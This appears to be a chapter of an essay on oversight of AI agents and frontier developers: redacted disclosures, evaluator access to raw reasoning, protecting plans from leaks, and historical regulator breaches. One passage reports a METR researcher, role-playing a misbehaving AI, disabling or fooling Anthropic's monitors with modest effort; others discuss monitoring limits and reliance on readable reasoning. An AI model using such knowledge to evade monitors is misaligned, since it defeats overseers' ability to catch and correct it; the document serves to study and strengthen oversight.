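### A full version for officials, a redacted one for the public

Cryptography can't show whether a risk assessment is any good. For documents that a person has to read, lawmakers have mostly settled on requiring two versions of each. So far, these laws apply only to developers of the most advanced models, but a company with a trading agent can use the methods in these laws too.

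California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The same section lets them remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

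Some information goes only to the state. Under the text reproduced on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". They can submit these summaries confidentially through a Cal OES portal. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report made 24 hours later is too late to stop a trade, but it may be soon enough to shut down an agent that is still running.

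California's Attorney General also has to redact public reports about employees' disclosures. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* bars those reports from including information that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which the Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to it give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They must publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

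The European approach gives the overseer more information than California's does. Under California's redaction rule, the developer keeps the full text, and the quarterly reports to the state are summaries. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing would first have to obtain the original.

An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can also correct the public version without revealing that material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic. METR said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

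Redactions can reveal what they cover. A reader who sees a black bar wide enough for three digits can infer that the trade was between 100 and 999 units, so all redactions should be the same length. A developer could also publish a salted hash of each redacted passage, though California's rule doesn't require it. Officials with the full version could then confirm that it matches the public one, and everyone else could check a passage if the developer ever released it.

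### Giving evaluators the raw reasoning

Developers have more reason to protect a model's raw reasoning than almost any other document, because rivals can train on it, but they have shown it to outsiders. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Davies and Bearman add that the access included raw chains of thought, "under agreed terms". Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the result was a private report for each company and one public report on all four.

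With this access, METR concluded that the models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Outsiders could not have reached this finding alone, because it rested partly on what the companies had told METR about how the models were built. GPT-6 Astra relies on written reasoning less, so evaluators need to repeat the work.

One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This illustrates how much monitors can gain from seeing an agent's reasons as well as its actions, though the researcher presumably wrote the notes without trying to hide anything in them.

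Developers have stated some conditions for future access. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that it may share "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities", meaning to estimate the most a model could do, if this is proportionate to a specific aim. Anthropic, discussing the design of its models rather than their reasoning, says it would "generally seek" to share such information if it is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warns that leaks are likely to happen by accident. Both companies keep the decision for themselves. Davies and Bearman want developers to open raw reasoning to qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company, but they do not list compliance officers at customers' firms.

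Access of this kind depends on how well the evaluator keeps secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see that model's outputs, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. METR encrypts some sensitive files so that only approved computers can decrypt them. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

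The likely slips on METR's list are ordinary. Staff might put a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or bet on a prediction market about something they know from work. They might also confirm that METR does not have access to a model, which narrows down the models it could have access to. A compliance officer makes the same mistake by telling a friend "nothing today" on three Fridays out of four, because not saying it on the fourth suggests that something is happening.

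An overseer can also query data without reading it. Through a tool called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use its models. The tool returns descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic limited its own review of the findings to a few matters, such as user privacy and its confidential information, so it couldn't suppress a result just because it was unwelcome. With a similar tool, the company's auditor could learn that 3% of swaps took the payment address from an email, but not which of those emails was fake.

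### Which parts of a plan can stay private

A company can permanently limit some parts of an agent's plan to its overseers, because no deal depends on anyone else reading them. These parts include the agent's reasons, a price ceiling it never sends to anyone, and trades it considered but didn't make. But if the company rents its model, the provider also sees all of this.

Trades and bids can stay private only until they take effect. The same is true of a slippage tolerance, even though it is a limit. On an exchange like Uniswap, the trader sends the minimum acceptable output as part of the transaction, so it becomes public with the trade. The company should set the tolerance for each trade from current market conditions, so that past trades don't reveal the next tolerance.

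No technique can make an agent's public actions, or the facts a counterparty has to check, readable only by the overseer. For example, a dealer must know which token it is selling, and a seller who relies on a wallet locked at $700 must be able to see that amount.

The company can move the boundaries, for example by buying from a dealer instead of on a public exchange. It should also ask what a counterparty will do with a figure before accepting that the counterparty must have it, because a proof that the figure meets some condition is often enough.

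### A schedule for the 200-unit swap

Suppose the company has to pay its supplier this Friday. The agent will swap 200 A for B in the public pool at a random minute between 12:00 and 16:00, which turns out to be 14:07, and will submit the trade privately. The wallet needs the officer's signature. A workable schedule looks like this:

| Part of the plan | Compliance officer | Others who need it | Public | Channel | Remaining leak |
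|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: at most 300 units a day | Always | Wallet software, always | Always | Company website; the wallet enforces it | An upper limit on every trade |
| Identity | Always | Outside auditor, each quarter | Wallet address, from the first trade | Private register that links the address to the company | Anyone who makes the link can read every past trade |
| Goal: pay the supplier in B | Thursday 16:00, with the invoice | Supplier, on payment | Never | Encrypted message | Regular payments to the same address |
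| Action: swap 200 A for B | Friday 10:00 | Wallet provider, forwarding server and builders, 14:07 | On execution | Encrypted message, then private submission | Anyone who handles the trade could pass it on |
| Exact minute | After execution | Wallet software, after approval | On execution | The wallet draws it at random | A one in 240 guess |
| Tolerance: 1% | Friday 10:00 | The same handlers, 14:07 | On execution | Part of the transaction | A hint about next week's tolerance |
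| Reasons: quotes and source of the address | Friday 10:00 | Model provider, throughout | Never | Encrypted message and log | The provider's copy |
| Rejected option: buying from a dealer | On request | The dealer, when asked for a quote | Never | Log | The dealer knows that someone wants B |
| Record | Any time | Outside auditor, each quarter | Executed trades, permanently | Chained log, with a fingerprint to the officer each evening | The pattern of past trades |

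The officer has two hours to check the invoice, the address and the amount. The officer doesn't need to know the exact minute of payment for these checks, so the wallet picks it at random after the officer has signed. Over a year, the officer can check that the minutes are spread evenly across the window.

The reasons in the schedule are facts that the officer can check elsewhere, not the model's raw reasoning, which the provider probably won't release.

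The officer is one more person who could leak the trade. If each of the five other handlers has a 1% chance of leaking it, adding an officer with the same chance raises the total risk from 4.9% to 5.9%. If every leak leads to a full sandwich, the extra reader costs an average of 0.019 B on this swap. A payment to a thief would cost all 196 B, so the officer has to prevent one such loss in about every 10,500 swaps to be worth the risk. In the invented monitoring example, two swaps in 10,000 were harmful and the officer stopped 60% of those, which is about one in every 8,300 swaps. On those figures, reading every plan in advance is only just worthwhile. The company would do better to have software check the small swaps and send the officer only swaps that are large or suspicious.

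The schedule also needs a rule for a Friday when nobody signs. Staff will want to let the agent pay the waiting supplier without approval, but if they do, a thief will learn to send fake invoices late on Friday afternoons. The company should instead appoint a second officer who can sign, and let the payment be late if neither officer does.

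## When the overseer leaks, misuses or cannot share what it sees

The compliance officer reads Friday's plan at 10:00, two hours before the trading window opens. Anyone who hacks or bribes the officer gets the same head start. Regulators have faced this problem for years, because they also hold information that traders would pay to see early.

### Company results stolen from a regulator

US companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through an online system called EDGAR. A company can first send a private "test filing" to check that EDGAR will process the real one. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that a test filing might contain the company's actual quarterly results. In 2016, intruders took thousands of test filings, according to Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019).

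Federal prosecutors in New Jersey, who brought a parallel criminal case, gave a timeline of one theft. A company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 pm on May 19, 2016, and the hackers copied it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced its results at 4:02, and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

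In January 2019, the SEC (2019) charged a Ukrainian hacker, six traders and two firms. The defendants traded on at least 157 unpublished results between May and October 2016, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. They made over $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement. The SEC said the hacker and some of the traders had also taken part in a similar attack on newswires, which receive companies' announcements before the public does. Two of the nine defendants settled in April 2020, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

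Companies could have tested with invented numbers at that stage, because EDGAR only had to check that a file would load. The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016, but its chairman, Jay Clayton, learned of it only in August 2017, according to ThinkAdvisor (2019), and told the public the following month. The people who had sold shares to the thieves bore the loss, so they had more financial reason than the SEC to prevent the theft.

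### The source code that traders would not hand over

Trading firms had already raised the same worry about another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets. In late 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated trading. One rule would have required firms to keep the source code of their trading programs, with a history of changes, and to open it to inspection like their other business records. Staff from the CFTC or the Justice Department could have read the code without a subpoena.

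The CFTC argued that it might need the code to work out why a market had malfunctioned. Order records show what a program did, but not what it would have done at a different price or which instruction caused the problem. Investigators also need the version that was running at the time, which the firm may since have overwritten.

The firms replied that their code was their most valuable property. It sets out when a program will buy, how much, and when it will give up, so a rival with a copy could trade against it or imitate it. Hackers had recently stolen millions of personnel records from another federal agency. A few years earlier, the exchange operator CME had complained that outside economists working at the CFTC had published research based on confidential trading data. A firm that receives a subpoena can also ask a court to narrow it before handing anything over.

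In November 2016, the CFTC's commissioners approved a compromise proposal by two votes to one. Staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners themselves had authorised. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who voted against it, objected that a special call still bypassed the protections of a subpoena. The EDGAR thefts had ended weeks before, but the public didn't yet know about them.

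In 2020, the CFTC withdrew its proposed Regulation AT and replaced it with broad principles that require exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, but it can still subpoena code.

The two sides disagreed less about preserving the code than about who could demand it and how. A regulator can require a firm to preserve every version and file a salted fingerprint of each one, then read the code at the firm's offices after something goes wrong. This would meet most of the CFTC's stated need without creating a government collection of trading strategies. It would not help a regulator search many firms' code for a shared fault before an accident. Firms would also have to accept some inspections at short notice.

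### Wiretap requests in the wrong hands

A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to be able to intercept calls when a court orders it. That gives the police access that ordinary people don't have, but the companies have to protect that access.

In November 2024, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telephone companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The agencies did not say in their statement that the hackers had used the interception equipment to listen to calls. In December, a White House official said nine companies had been affected.

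The requests would be valuable to a spy even without any recordings, because they could show which people US investigators were watching. Similarly, if the company's auditor asks for every payment to one supplier, a dishonest employee who sees the request knows what the auditor suspects. The company therefore has to protect the record of what overseers read as carefully as it protects the plans.

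CISA later advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages. Telephone companies can't read these messages, so the police can't read them through the companies either. In January 2025, the US communications regulator ruled that the 1994 law requires telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it reversed that ruling in November.

### A relay that revealed trades too early

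An intermediary can also leak because its software makes a mistake. On Ethereum, finished blocks usually pass from a builder to a validator through an intermediary called a relay. A validator who saw the trades first could rearrange them for profit, so the relay is supposed to reveal them in this order:

1. The builder sends the relay a full block.
2. The relay shows the validator only the header, a summary that doesn't contain the trades.
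3. The validator signs the header, which commits it to that block.
4. The relay releases the trades.

In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited a flaw in the third step to target sandwich traders' bots. They proposed at least eight "lure" transactions, according to the indictment quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*. The bots responded by placing orders for thinly traded tokens, which were meant to be resold within the same block.

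One of the brothers' validators then returned an invalid signature, and the relay revealed the block's contents anyway. The brothers replaced the lure purchases with sales, as DL News' *Court dispatch* explains. The bots' orders still went through, so the brothers received about $25 million and the bots were left with tokens they couldn't easily sell. Developers have since fixed the flaw.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and other crimes in May 2024. They argued that switching the transactions and sending an invalid signature were both deceptions. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, answered that the lure transactions made no promise about their order in the block. The first trial ended in November 2025 with a divided jury, and some jurors told the judge they had cried or lost sleep, according to DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*.

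On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood that mattered to the outcome, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She stressed that she was not deciding whether their conduct was right or moral. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, attributes the result to the bug itself, because the false fields in the header had no effect on the relay's behaviour. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors can't appeal a judge's acquittal after a jury has deadlocked, so the case is probably over.

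Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The company can't count on criminal law to punish someone who exploits early access to its plan, so it should prohibit this in its contracts with everyone who handles the plan. Its software also needs to verify a reader's whole commitment before decrypting anything, and to reveal nothing if any check fails.

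### When the public cannot check the overseer

Even if an overseer leaks nothing, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its judgement is sound. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models and discusses the monitoring's limitations.

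Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version made them think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could learn this from METR's review but couldn't judge by how much.

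Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions. Disclosing the veto was useful because even an unused one could make a reviewer more cautious.

Anthropic redacted METR's next assessment more heavily. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That danger is real, since a description of what speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But the redactions are a greater loss to the public because much of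 the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can more safely rely on a trusted person's summary of a clear result than on that person's interpretation of an ambiguous one.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot test that judgement against all the evidence behind it.

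Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. In her view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Davies and Bearman similarly object that developers' disclosures about monitoring rest on private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. They want evaluators embedded in the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat their audit with deeper access.

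Better access would help, but the public would still have to trust the auditor. That matters less when the auditor answers a precise question. If an auditor confirms that no swap exceeded 300 units, outsiders know what was checked, and a second auditor should get the same answer. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's monitoring is "adequate", so outsiders need to see the evidence or at least hear from both. Companies can therefore keep more evidence private when they have first agreed on a precise test.

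### One store or several

An auditor who holds plans for many companies must also decide where to keep them. One large store is a tempting target, but dividing it doesn't automatically reduce the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

- stealing all the plans would cost their owners $10 million;
- a single central store has a 2% chance of a break-in each year;
- the alternative is ten stores, each with a tenth of the plans and its own independent 2% chance.

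The central store's expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. The ten stores have an expected loss of 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, which is the same. The chance of losing everything falls from 2% to almost nothing, but the chance of at least one break-in rises to 18%. The choice then depends on how the assumptions change:

| Change to the assumptions | Expected loss, one store | Expected loss, ten stores |
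|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Small stores have weaker security, with a 4% chance each | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The large store attracts more attackers, raising its chance to 5% | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| A thief with the whole collection can do twice the damage | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| One flaw could open all ten small stores, with a 1% chance | $200,000 | $298,000 |

Threshold encryption can protect the plans much better. Suppose five keepers each hold a piece of the key, and any three can decrypt the plans. If each keeper has an independent 2% chance of a break-in in a year, the chance that a thief gets three pieces that year is about 0.008%, and the expected loss is under $800. But if all five use the same software and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes them all, the expected loss rises to about $101,000. The auditor would gain far more from finding keepers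 who use different software than from adding a sixth who uses the same software.

These figures cover only theft of the key. Once someone has decrypted a plan to read it, a thief can take it from that person's laptop.

### Limiting the damage a reader can do

An overseer can't leak or misuse a plan it never receives. An auditor can check a spending cap from daily totals, and a supplier can test the company's payment system with fake invoices. If the auditor needs the full text, the company can let them read it on its own system and take away only a fingerprint of it.

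Deleting plans early protects old price ceilings and habits that would help someone predict the next trade. If an auditor receives 10,000 plans a month and keeps them for one month instead of a year, a thief who breaks in once gets 10,000 plans rather than 120,000. Early deletion would have done little against the EDGAR thieves, who kept returning for new files and used them within minutes. For pending trades, it is better to send the plan later, leaving the officer just enough time to check it.

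Logging who reads each plan can help trace a leak, provided that each reader sees only some of the plans. Someone other than the readers should keep the log. Suppose an auditor opens one plan in 20 at random, somebody front-runs three swaps, and the auditor had opened the plans for all three. The chance of this coincidence is one in 8,000. With ten such auditors, the chance that at least one would match all three by coincidence is about one in 800, which justifies an investigation but doesn't prove guilt. An officer who reads every plan will match every leak, so the log can't implicate that officer.

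The company can test an officer who reads everything by adding decoys, which are invented plans, to the officer's queue and watching whether anyone buys the token just before the supposed trade. Some people will buy it by chance, so the company also writes decoys that nobody sees to measure how often this happens. If chance purchases come before 2% of the supposed trades, 200 unseen decoys should produce about four matches. Fourteen matches from 200 decoys that the officer read would be very hard to explain innocently.

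If there are several readers, the company can give each a different combination of decoys. Three decoys are enough to identify one leaker among seven readers, if the leaker acts on every decoy they receive. The decoys have to stay inside the private channel, because sending the market an order that the company intends to cancel can count as illegal "spoofing". They also have to look like ordinary plans, and the company should occasionally cancel a few genuine plans so that a cancellation doesn't reveal a decoy.

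Overseers should not trade in anything they oversee. US law makes it a felony, with some exceptions, for CFTC staff to trade the futures they regulate. The company can impose a similar ban by contract and extend it to accounts the officer controls for other people. A ban gives honest officers a clear rule and makes dishonest ones easier to punish, but it doesn't protect against hackers.

The auditor should also publish an account of what it had to leave out. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is a good model, with a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The company's auditor could write each quarter that it had examined 30,000 plans and found 14 breaches of policy, and that the company had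 withheld the details of nine because they would identify suppliers. It should add whether those nine made it more or less confident in the company's controls. A front-runner would learn almost nothing from that addition, and the auditor's contract should forbid the company to remove it.
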